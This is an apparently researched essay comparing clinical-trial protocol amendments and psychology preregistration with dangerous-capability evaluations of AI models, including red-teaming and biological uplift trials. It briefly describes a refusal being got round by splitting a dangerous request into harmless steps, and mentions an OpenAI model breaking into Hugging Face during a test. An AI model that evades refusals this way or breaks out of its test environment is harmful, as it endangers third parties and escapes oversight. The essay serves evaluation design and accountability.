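The US government's trial of remdesivir for Covid-19 shows how even a drastic change can be credible when the people proposing it haven't seen any outcome data. *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19* (Beigel et al., 2020) describes how the trial was originally going to compare how ill patients were on day 15. By March 2020, evidence from outside the trial suggested that the illness often lasted longer than doctors had expected, so day 15 might be too early. The trial's statisticians proposed measuring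 the time to recovery instead. By then 72 patients had enrolled, but the statisticians had seen no outcome data and didn't know who was getting the drug.

Patients on remdesivir recovered in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 on placebo. They also did better on the original measure, which the researchers still reported. If the statisticians had known the drug was failing on the original measure, the same amendment would have looked suspect, even with the same medical argument for it.

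The analysis needs similar protection. A statistical analysis plan specifies which patients to count, how to handle missing data and which tests to run. Under ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (E9, 1998), the statisticians finalise this plan before anyone reveals who received which treatment, and they record the dates of both steps. Before finalising it, they can inspect the data with the treatment labels hidden. If 40 patients have missed their final visit, the statisticians can decide how to count them without knowing which choice would help the drug. The European Medicines Agency's guideline allows departures from the plan once the treatments are revealed only in exceptional circumstances, and the sponsor has to justify and report them.

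Someone still has to watch the results in case the drug is killing people or works so well that withholding it from the placebo group would be wrong. Many large trials give this job to an independent data monitoring committee. The committee compares the groups while the sponsor's trial team stays blind, and recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial, but the sponsor makes the final decision. ICH doesn't require every trial to have such a committee.

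The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and many doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The monitoring board saw more deaths among patients taking two of the drugs than among those on placebo, and the researchers stopped those treatments in 1989. The board could act on these results without showing them to the people recruiting and treating the patients. Echt and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, counted 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

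ICH also recommends ways to protect scoring and records. If classifying an outcome takes judgment, such as deciding whether a patient died of heart disease, a committee can do it without knowing which treatment the patient received. The sponsor shouldn't have exclusive control of the data that hospitals enter, because it could then change them without anyone noticing. When someone corrects an entry, the original has to stay visible.

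### Planning the looks and the changes

Repeated looks at the results make a false positive more likely, but a trial can allow for this by dividing its permitted error among the looks in advance. Suppose a trial plans five evenly spaced looks and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. It can stop and declare a difference only if the p-value is below the cutoff for that look. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method uses the same strict cutoff every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 method makes it very hard to stop early and saves most of the permitted error for the end.

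| Look | Pocock cutoff | O'Brien–Fleming cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

A p-value of 0.03 at the third look would count as significant in a trial with a single analysis, but here the trial would continue under either method. The same value at the fifth look would be a success under O'Brien and Fleming's method and a failure under Pocock's. A sponsor that chose its method after seeing the data could therefore choose its result, so the protocol should specify when the looks will happen and what would stop the trial. Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed in 1983 how to tie the error budget to the amount of data collected, which allows the dates of the looks to shift, although the correction can fail if someone moves a look because of the results.

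Adaptive designs apply the same idea to changes other than stopping. The FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) defines them as designs that allow "prospectively planned modifications" based on accumulating data. For example, a trial might plan to start with three doses and drop the least effective one after 300 patients. ICH's draft guideline E20, released for consultation in 2025, uses a similar definition.

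If the rule for dropping a dose is set before the trial, statisticians can simulate the trial thousands of times, including the choice of dose, and find out how often it would make an ineffective drug look effective. They can then tighten the cutoff for statistical significance to compensate. If the sponsor drops the dose without having planned to, patients notice no difference, but statisticians can't make this correction because they don't know what the sponsor would have done with different data.

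Adaptive designs still have problems. The dose a trial keeps will tend to look better than it is, because luck is part of why it did best. An adaptation can also reveal results that should stay hidden. If a trial doubles in size under a published formula, the sponsor may be able to work out that the drug's effect so far is small, so sponsors sometimes keep the exact formula in a document with restricted access.

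ICH suggests writing acceptable ranges into the protocol to reduce deviations and amendments. If the protocol allows the final visit between weeks 11 and 13, a patient who comes two days late doesn't cause a deviation. But ranges and adaptive rules help only with changes that somebody foresaw. The remdesivir researchers needed an ordinary amendment because they had misjudged how long the illness would last.

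### How often sponsors amend their protocols

The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development has collected amendment data from drug companies and the contractors that run their trials. Getz and colleagues published the results in *The Impact of Protocol Amendments on Clinical Trial Performance and Cost* (2016) and *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact on Clinical Trial Performance* (2024).

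| | 2016 study | 2024 study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protocols in the sample | 836 | 950 |
| Protocols with at least one amendment | 57% | 76% |
| Amendments that companies considered avoidable | 45% | 23% |

The median direct cost of a substantial amendment was $141,000 in Phase 2 and $535,000 in Phase 3, according to the 2016 study. In the 2024 study, an average of 260 days passed between recognising the need for a change and receiving the last approval. For an average of 215 days, hospitals in the same trial worked under different versions of the protocol.

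Review by a single regulator accounts for only part of that delay, since the EU's ordinary procedure takes at most 80 days for a complete application. Companies must also agree on the change internally, and a large trial may need approval from many committees. The 215 days are more worrying for the trial's result, because patients who join in the same week may be following different protocols.

These figures show that prior approval doesn't prevent frequent changes, even expensive ones. They don't show whether the changes made the trials better or worse. The 2016 study found that trials with substantial amendments took longer, but the longer a trial runs, the more chances there are for an amendment to become necessary, so the amendments may not have caused all of the delay. The companies judged which of their own amendments were avoidable, and the two samples came from different groups of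 companies, so the fall in the avoidable share from 45% to 23% could reflect better planning, a different mix of trials or more lenient judgments.

Still, if nearly half of the amendments in the earlier sample were avoidable, many sponsors were starting trials with protocols they hadn't thought through. A company that expects to be able to amend the protocol later has less reason to get the first version right.

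### Whether readers learn about the changes

An approved amendment may still go unreported in the final article. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford, checked for this in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The journals were the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard under which authors should disclose changes to a trial's outcomes, which are the measures used to judge a treatment.

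*COMPare: a prospective cohort study correcting and monitoring 58 misreported trials in real time* (Goldacre et al., 2019) compared each article with the protocol from before the trial started or, if that wasn't public, with the trial's registry entry. It counted only undeclared changes as misreporting.

Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to send the journal a correction letter. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, which are the main measures of success, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without labeling them as new.

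The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. *The BMJ* published the letters it received and corrected an article. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published its letters, but its editors disputed COMPare's method. One objection is that registry entries are often vague or out of date, so an article can differ from the registry and still match the full protocol. This objection matters because only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began.

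COMPare shows that undeclared changes were common even in journals that had promised to prevent them, but it doesn't show that researchers made the changes because of the results. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan et al., 2004) provides better evidence that they did. It compared the protocols of 102 Danish trials, obtained from ethics committees, with the published articles. In 62% of the trials, the articles had changed, added or left out at least one primary outcome. For results on whether a treatment worked, the odds of full reporting were more than twice as high if the result was statistically significant. Of the 49 researchers who answered a survey, 42 denied having any unreported outcomes, despite clear evidence that they did.

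Two reporting standards for clinical trials, both updated in 2025, address amendments. Under SPIRIT 2025, which covers protocols, researchers should identify the protocol version, say where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan, and explain how they will tell the people concerned about important changes. They should also say who will see interim results and who can stop the trial. Under CONSORT 2025, which covers the final article, they should report important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, and give the reasons for them.

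Both standards depend on others to enforce them. The journals in COMPare had already endorsed an earlier version of CONSORT, under which authors were supposed to disclose changed outcomes, but COMPare still found undeclared changes in the trials they published. The 2025 version calls for access to the protocol and analysis plan, which may do more good because it helps outsiders check. COMPare could find the undeclared changes only because the trials' original plans were on public record, and AI developers rarely make such plans public.

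### What carries over to AI evaluations

The EU's definition of a substantial modification also suits AI evaluations. An AI team could ask whether a change is likely to affect the reliability of the result, and so treat a change to the pass mark differently from a change of server. Blinding the person who decides on a change is also easier than in medicine. A colleague can review a proposed fix to a grading script without seeing the model's score, whereas a doctor may guess from side effects which patients are getting the drug.

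Dividing the allowed chance of error among several runs in advance also works for AI evaluations. In the earlier 50-task example, stopping at the first reassuring score in up to four runs raised the chance of wrongly clearing the model with a 25% success rate from 16% to 51%. If the developer planned the four runs beforehand and cleared the model only at 7 or fewer tasks solved, instead of 9, the chance would be about 17%, almost the same as for a single run.

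The review timetable for clinical trials is too slow for AI evaluations. Trials last for years, so their sponsors can wait for a committee that meets once a month. An evaluation like METR's can take as little as a week or two, so it could be over long before a 49-day review was. An AI team that finds a broken task needs an answer within days, or it will be tempted to leave the task broken.

Ethics committees review changes to a trial mainly because a new dose or procedure could hurt participants. Most AI evaluations have no human participants, so one of the strongest reasons for slow, cautious review doesn't apply. They can still endanger other people, as when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during a test. Staff need to be able to stop a run like that immediately, just as doctors can lower a dangerous dose.

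AI developers can also repeat an experiment under a new protocol by doing a bridging run, whereas doctors can't treat the same stroke again. Trials therefore have to rely more on preventing bad changes, while AI developers can allow more changes and check their effects. This advantage is smaller when the tasks involve people or a limited supply of secret questions.

Randomised trials have the advantage of a control group. If the blood-pressure trial raises its age limit, it still assigns new patients at random to the drug group or the placebo group, so the comparison between the groups stays fair. A dangerous capability evaluation often compares one model's score with a fixed threshold. If the tasks get harder partway through, the score falls, which might reverse the evaluation's conclusion.

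The incentives also differ. A drug company usually wants to find an effect, and most of the rules guard against finding one that isn't there, whereas an AI developer usually hopes to find no dangerous capability. The closest medical equivalent is a trial meant to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one. E9 warns that many flaws in the design or conduct of such trials bias the result towards equivalence. For example, if patients in both groups forget to take their drug, the groups will look alike. Similarly, weak prompts and broken tasks make a model look safe. Sticking to the plan is less of a safeguard when the plan's faults favour the result the developer wants, so a good rule for AI evaluations would need to make it easy to improve elicitation mid-run.

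The biggest difference between clinical trials and AI evaluations is that trials have a regulator independent of the sponsor. The regulator can halt a trial, and it must accept the results before the drug can be sold. EU rules also require sponsors to keep the trial's essential documents for at least 25 years and give officials access to them. A drug company that changes its protocol carelessly may therefore lose its chance of approval after years of work. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice don't require a regulator to accept an AI developer's rule-out before release, so a developer that adopted all the paperwork used in drug trials would still have no outside body able to refuse the result.

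## What has research on preregistration found about departures from a plan?

Many psychologists preregister their studies, recording the plan before they see the data, though no regulator in their field can refuse a study because the researchers changed its plan. Researchers proposed preregistration as early as the 1950s, according to the dissertation *Preregistration in psychology*. It became common only in the 2010s, after psychologists had tried and failed to repeat many important findings.

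Preregistration is meant to let readers tell a prediction from an explanation found afterwards. Suppose a researcher measures 20 effects of a training course and finds that only memory for names improved. The researcher could write the paper as if the study had always been about names, but a time-stamped plan would show whether it had. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefit as letting readers see which decisions came before the data and which came later. The plan doesn't forbid later decisions. In this literature, a deviation is any difference between the plan and the finished study, whether or not someone approved it.

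### How often researchers depart from their plans

In *Comparing dream to reality* (2021), Claesen, Gomes and colleagues checked every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles had 38 plans between them, but the team couldn't use 11. They couldn't find or identify the final version of four plans, and the other seven lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis.

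Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plans and one disclosed every deviation. The remaining 24 had at least one deviation that the article didn't fully disclose, and nine of those disclosed none of their deviations. Undisclosed deviations were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding data (12 studies).

Some deviations were tiny. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and said so. When Claesen and colleagues contacted the researchers, some said that a journal reviewer had asked for the change, that the plan contained a typo, or that the detail had seemed too trivial to report. Claesen and colleagues counted incomplete disclosures but didn't measure whether the changes affected the results, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often a paper was misleading.

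When a plan was too vague to check, they also assumed that the researchers had followed it. A researcher who promises only to "exclude outliers" can hardly break that promise, because it doesn't set a cutoff, such as a score of 100. Likewise, if an AI developer doesn't say which tests will be decisive, an audit that counted deviations would make it look more reliable than a developer with a precise plan.

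Researchers have found similar problems in other fields. Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues (2024) examined gambling research in *Preregistration specificity and adherence*. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that the psychologist Peter Clayson and his team audited studies that measure electrical activity in the brain (EEG). Other examples are *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* and *The Uptake of Preregistration*, which covers sports science.

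| Audit | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claesen and colleagues | 27 psychology studies | 89% had an undisclosed deviation |
| Heirene and colleagues | 20 gambling studies | 65% had an undisclosed deviation |
| *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* | About 14 autism articles | About 72% had an undisclosed deviation |
| The Transmitter | 92 published EEG studies | 84% did not fully match the plan |
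| *The Uptake of Preregistration* | 134 sports science articles that stated a hypothesis | 69% had no hypothesis in the plan, or a different one |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the auditors counted different things. Clayson's figure, for example, includes studies that left planned details out of the final paper. But all five audits suggest that undisclosed deviations are common. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a larger audit of 300 psychology studies, also found frequent undisclosed deviations, as well as plans that often lacked detail. COMPare found the same problem in leading medical journals. Clayson thinks busy researchers probably don't prioritize reporting small changes they expect to be harmless, and doesn't suspect fraud.

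### Reviewing the plan before the data exist

In a Registered Report, a journal sends the hypotheses and methods to reviewers before the researchers collect any data, when they can still fix a weak design. If the reviewers accept the plan, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. In 2013, the neuroscience journal *Cortex* became the first to offer Registered Reports.

In one comparison cited in *Preregistration in practice*, 44% of Registered Reports had positive results, compared with 96% of studies without preregistration. Part of the gap may come from researchers choosing Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubted.

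The evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker. The main study in *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies didn't have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors, although more of them calculated in advance how many participants they needed. Two earlier comparisons found fewer positive results with preregistration, but their preregistered groups included Registered Reports.

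An AI developer could copy the registered report format by asking outside reviewers to accept its tasks, scoring and pass mark before the first scored attempt. The reviewers could object to weak prompts or a pass mark that is too lenient. In psychology, the promise of publication removes a researcher's reason to prefer a positive result. It would help less here, because a developer would still prefer a low score.

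### When a deviation improves a test

The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) that researchers shouldn't treat every deviation as a problem. He judges deviations partly by how they affect the severity of a test, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that a claim would very probably fail if it were false.

In the earlier 50-task example, a single run is a fairly severe test, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would score above the mark 84% of the time. Reporting the lowest score from four independent variants cuts that chance to 49% and makes the test much less severe, even if the reported score is the same.

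Lakens argues that a deviation can make a test less severe and still make the conclusion more valid. Suppose the team discovers that ten of its 50 tasks test general chemistry knowledge that no attacker would need. Dropping them makes the score a better measure of the danger, but a score based on 40 tasks depends more on luck. With the mark lowered in proportion, from 9 to 7, a model that can solve a quarter of such tasks would score at or below the mark about 18% of the time instead of 16%, which is a small enough increase to accept for a test of the right ability.

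The risk of error is higher, and impossible to calculate, if the team looked for irrelevant tasks only because the first score was alarming. Mark Rubin, a critic of preregistration, argues similarly in *Preregistration, Severity, and Deviations* that once researchers may deviate in response to their data, readers can't work out the true error rate, so they can judge a test's severity no better with a flexible plan than with no plan. Mayo defends preregistration in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) and sides with Lakens.

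Rubin is right that a log of deviations doesn't restore the original error rate. But the log lets readers see what changed and when, and often what the original plan would have shown. They can then give less weight to a result that depends on a suspicious change, or ask for a new run.

Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton designed a standard table for such a log in *Best Laid Plans* (2024). Researchers give each deviation its own row and record the type of change, the reason, the timing, the plan's original wording, a description of the deviation and its likely effect on a reader's interpretation. They choose the timing from five stages, ranging from before data collection to after the planned analysis has produced results. An AI team that dropped the ten chemistry tasks might fill in the table like this.

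| Field | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Type | Exclusion criteria |
| Reason | The team gained new knowledge |
| Timing | After the results were known |
| Original wording | "The score is the number of tasks solved out of 50." |
| Description | We dropped ten tasks that test general chemistry and lowered the mark from 9 to 7. |
| Reader impact | The model solved 11 of the original 50 tasks, which is above the mark. It solved 7 of the remaining 40, which is not. The change reverses the conclusion. |

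A developer that reported only "7 out of 40" would be telling the truth but hiding the most important fact about the evaluation.

The template has a separate part for decisions that the plan left open. For example, if the plan doesn't say how to score refusals, a team that counts them as failures hasn't departed from the plan, but readers still need to know when the team made that choice. Willroth and Atherton also advise researchers who already know the results to leave the preregistration unedited and report any change separately.

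Under their guidance, researchers can justify a deviation if the plan is impossible to carry out or if the change clearly improves the study. Otherwise, they should follow the plan and report the alternative alongside it. Researchers could justify replacing a corrupted file, for example, but not loosening the standard for a significant result.

Researchers may worry that admitting a deviation will count against them. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 editors of psychology journals how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The average was 3.3 if the researchers disclosed and explained the deviation, and 1.3 if a reviewer discovered it. These 34 were a fifth of the editors they contacted, and may have been unusually interested in the subject. The Leibniz Institute for Psychology describes deviations as "quite normal" in *PreReg*,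 its online form for recording them.

### The sceptics

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistics and the theory behind them. If the theory is too vague to imply a particular result, specifying the analysis in advance doesn't make the result more informative. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will improve researchers' theories.

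Berna Devezer and colleagues make a more technical objection in *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform* (2021). They show that researchers can validly use the same data to choose an analysis and to test a hypothesis if the analysis correctly accounts for how the data influenced the choice. The rule researchers often hear, that they must never use the same data for both, is therefore too broad.

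The first objection applies to dangerous capability evaluations. If a set of virology questions is a poor guide to whether someone could make a virus, publishing the questions and pass mark a year ahead won't make it a better one, and a team could follow its plan and still release a dangerous model.

Supporters of preregistration can accept this. Simmons and colleagues compared preregistration to random assignment in the title of a 2021 article, calling both "neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science". Random assignment can't rescue a trial that measures the wrong outcome, but it prevents one kind of error. Similarly, a preregistered pass mark stops a developer from moving the mark unnoticed, even if the test needs improvement. Supporters can also reply to Devezer and colleagues that, to correct for choices made after seeing the data, a statistician has to know what those choices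 were, and a dated plan with a log of changes is a good way to find out.

The sceptics are more convincing when they argue against treating preregistration as a mark of quality. The comparison of 193 pairs of studies gives little reason to trust a result more just because a plan exists. Readers have to check whether the plan was specific and whether the researchers followed it.

### Preregistering for the next model

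Preregistration is harder in AI research because the model being studied is usually available before anyone writes a plan. A researcher can try dozens of prompts on a public model, pick the one that gives the desired answer and then preregister it. The time stamp would be genuine, but it would be little evidence that the researcher chose the prompt before seeing the results.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to avoid this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher develops the procedure on current models and preregisters it, with rules for which future models qualify. The real test then uses the first qualifying model to be released. Because that model doesn't exist yet when the researcher preregisters, the prompt can't have been tuned on it.

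Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the correct result. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated. Presumably none were, because chatbots weren't yet widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of the two days had fewer calories. The correct answer should have been the second day about half the time. The team ran 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, sampling settings and number of items per prompt, on 14 models released before its preregistration and six released after.

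A result counted as a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. When the same configuration ran on the next model, 17 of 23 false findings disappeared on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries. The preregistered part of the experiment covered seven configurations that had produced a false finding just before the preregistration. Six did not produce one on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

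These results are good evidence that a finding picked from many configurations often won't replicate, but weaker evidence that switching to a new model solves the problem. A model choosing between the diaries at random would pick the second day at least 53 times out of 100 in about 31% of runs. Many of the false findings may therefore have been luck, and might also have disappeared if the team had given the same model 100 new diaries. Only about a quarter of usable diary results counted as false findings, so about three-quarters of the false findings would have disappeared even if one model's results were unrelated to the next model's.

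The experiment also departed slightly from its own plan. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 shortly before the preregistration, which didn't list it among the earlier models. Thomas and colleagues added it anyway and said in a footnote that this didn't bear on the confirmatory analysis. But the seven configurations are the ones that produced false findings on GPT-5.4. If they had used GPT-5.3 Chat, the most recent model on their list, there would have been five such configurations, and all five would have failed on Grok 4.20. The conclusion would have been the same, but readers can check this only because the paper gives the result for every model and configuration.

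Academic researchers can wait for the next model, since the median wait in this study would have been about ten days, but a developer has to evaluate the model it is about to release. The developer could still settle its protocol on earlier snapshots and then run it on the release candidate. However, prompts tuned on an older snapshot may draw out less of the new model's ability and cause the evaluation to wrongly rule out a dangerous capability. A better plan would fix the tasks, the scoring and the amount of tuning, but let the team write new prompts using separate tuning tasks.

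### What good deviation logs record

The benchmark in *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) asks models 916 questions about amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law as of particular dates. Nicolaysen preregistered two runs and published a log with 30 entries, each with a reference to the file and line that document it. The first plan became public at 16:18:04 UTC on October 16, 2026, about 13 minutes before the first model answered a pilot question.

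Some entries are trivial, such as a new folder for the results. Others record decisions Nicolaysen made after seeing the models' answers. Nicolaysen read answers from one small model, saw that nearly half had hit the length limit, stopped the run, changed the prompt format and started again. Nicolaysen also decided to leave a second model out of the comparisons because none of its 20 pilot answers was readable, but later reversed that decision. The plan required Nicolaysen to publish the list of models before any result, but Nicolaysen published it only after analysing the first run.

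The second run tested, among other things, whether models did worse in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards. After the run, Nicolaysen decided not to interpret the results of any model that gave mostly unreadable answers on this task. The new rule excluded two results that had supported the hypothesis under the original plan, so it would be hard to accuse Nicolaysen of changing the plan to get a positive finding. The same rule would look more suspicious if an AI developer introduced it after a model had scored above a danger threshold, because it could exclude an unwelcome result. A log of changes therefore needs to show which way each one moved the conclusion.

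The second run also shows the value of planning more than one analysis. Nicolaysen tested whether models more often give outdated answers about rules that changed after their training data ended. In the main analysis, the difference was 17.8 percentage points. A stricter analysis, also in the plan, accounted for wrong guesses being more likely to match an old value when a rule has had many of them. This reduced the difference to 3.9 points, which could easily have been due to chance, and Nicolaysen concluded that the finding wasn't robust. Because both analyses were on record beforehand, it would have been obvious if the stricter one had been left out.

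Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, treated a deviation more strictly. They preregistered four studies of harnesses, the prompts and software that surround a model. In the fourth, they failed to record digital fingerprints of the exact inputs before the first replication run, which makes it harder for readers to confirm that the inputs stayed the same. They therefore downgraded every result of that study from a test of a hypothesis to a description.

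Their earlier work shows why a plan should also leave room for repairs. They began with an automated search for better harnesses, which appeared to find an improvement, and the gain appeared again on new questions. An audit then found that the software had been sending the model the correct answer along with each question. Repeating the experiment couldn't expose the mistake, because every repeat contained it. When they later planted defects, repeating the test reproduced the distortion in 9 of the 20 cases they could assess. A team that freezes its protocol without checking what the model receives may preserve a serious bug.

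### What a developer could put on record

The plan for an AI evaluation has to cover settings that researchers often don't report even in finished papers. *Frontier Lag*, a preregistered study, found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. If the plan doesn't specify that setting, a developer could switch it between runs without departing from the plan.

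The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers sometimes preregister their evaluations. Researchers also preregister some uplift trials with human participants. Dangerous capability tests are difficult to preregister in full because publishing the tasks could help attackers or let future models learn the answers. But a developer can keep the tasks secret and still publish the rest. Nicolaysen withheld norregel's questions but published the plan, the scoring code and the list of excluded items.

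A developer could also file several private plans and reveal only the one that suited the result. Thomas and colleagues discuss this weakness, which affects preregistration in every field. Some registries reduce the risk by blocking near-duplicate plans or by making every plan public after a set period. Neither safeguard would apply if a developer kept its plans on its own servers.

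## Can red-teaming and studies with human participants follow a fixed protocol?

Both can follow a fixed protocol only partly. An expert red-teamer chooses each attempt based on what the model did last, so nobody can list the attempts beforehand, but the team can decide in advance how long testers work, what access they have and who judges the result. A study with human participants can specify almost everything in advance, as a clinical trial does, but participants may drop out or break the rules, and the model may change before they finish.

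### What a red team can fix

Suppose a virologist testing a model asks for help with a dangerous procedure, and the model refuses. The virologist then splits the request into harmless-looking steps, and the model answers several of them. The virologist should spend the rest of the day exploring this approach. If the protocol allowed only a prepared list of questions, the test would miss what the model can do, and evaluators would be more likely to wrongly rule out a dangerous capability.

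So the line of attack has to stay free, but the conditions around it don't. The plan in this table is invented.

| Condition | Entry in the plan | What could go wrong if someone changed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | The model without refusal training or filters, plus web search | Refusals in the public version could hide an ability |
| Hours | 60 for the team | A shorter exercise finds less |
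| Expertise | Six people with doctorates in virology | Less skilled testers may draw out less |
| Scoring rubric | 0 to 4, with a written description of each level | A 3 could become a 2 although the model is the same |
| Stopping rule | At 60 hours, or later if a tester is still following a lead | The team could stop as soon as it likes the answer |
| Judges | Two experts who did none of the testing | Testers may overrate or underrate their own discoveries |

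The length of a red-teaming exercise matters most when testers find nothing. If they have a 5% chance each hour of discovering how to get dangerous help from the model, they will miss it 36% of the time in 20 hours but only 5% of the time in 60. A manager who ends a 60-hour exercise after 20 hours because nothing has been found is therefore much more likely to conclude wrongly that the model can't give such help. Adding hours does less harm, because it can only uncover more of what the model can do. However, a success that takes experts 500 hours is weak evidence about what a novice could achieve.

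Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that many red-teaming exercises stop too early, as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether anyone could use it. They add that red-team reports rarely measure what people could do with ordinary tools such as web search.

Teams can also explore freely first and then run a fixed test. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends red-teaming for finding risks that evaluators can then measure more systematically. If the virologist's trick worked, colleagues could write 50 new requests of the same kind, set the scoring rules in advance, and run the requests on both the new model and its predecessor.

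### Published exercises

System cards usually give only short summaries of red-teaming. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 12 experts took part in the biological red-teaming, and their median rating of the model's help was 2 out of 4. A plan can fix the number of experts and the rating scale. But without a comparison group, each expert has to guess how far they would have got with a web search. Their guesses will differ, so replacing a few experts partway through could change the median.

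A red-teaming study can include a comparison group. In a 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. The teams worked out their own plans, while the researchers controlled which teams had a model and how to score the plans. Vaccaro and colleagues calculate that plans made with a model scored 0.94 times as high for viability as plans made without one, but the difference was not significant.

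In several trials, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that each group had 8 to 10 contracted participants and that the consultancy Deloitte did the grading. Anthropic therefore fixed the access, the time, the rubric and the judges, but let participants choose how to plan the acquisition. This gave them much of a red-teamer's freedom, although these were uplift trials and not red-teaming in the usual sense.

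Even with those conditions set, results can differ between trials. Vaccaro and colleagues report that in the trial described in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card, participants with the model scored 2.1 times as high as the control group. In a later trial, for the Claude 4 models, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.5 and no longer statistically significant. The groups were small, so chance could explain the difference, as could a change of participants or graders. A developer should therefore test an older model alongside the new one instead of relying on the older model's result from an earlier trial.

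### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most uplift studies have been small. Those listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) include one laboratory trial with 8 participants and another with 10. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, the one with 153 participants mentioned earlier.

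The researchers recruited people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and received no scientific instructions.

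Hong and colleagues registered the trial before the participants began. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. They registered the statistical analysis plan later, but before the researchers learned which group each participant was in. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled them so that the assessors couldn't tell which group each sample came from.

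Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues made several changes during the study, and an ethics committee approved all the protocol amendments.

| Change | When | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow people to move on from pipetting with errors of up to 10% instead of 5% | Day 2 | Few had met the original standard |
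| Require 1 microgram of DNA instead of 5 for the cloning milestone | Before the first sample | To match what the laboratory kit could produce |
| Require 20 billion virus copies per millilitre instead of 100 billion | After the study, before unblinding | Participants had received only small volumes of DNA |
| Use Fisher's exact test instead of a z-test | Before unblinding | There were too few successes for a z-test |

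The researchers lowered the virus threshold after the participants had finished, and this affected the primary outcome, so it is the change that deserves the most scrutiny. It is credible because, as in the remdesivir trial, the researchers were blinded and didn't know which group the change would help.

But blinding protects the comparison between the groups better than it protects the success rate. Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards if at least 5% of novices with a model succeeded. The 5.2% result would trigger them, but with the original virus threshold the rate might have been below 5%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) tells researchers not to change their measures mid-study and, if they have to, to report both the original and the revised analysis.

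### Why "no significant difference" isn't a rule-out

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The tasks were much harder than expected, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

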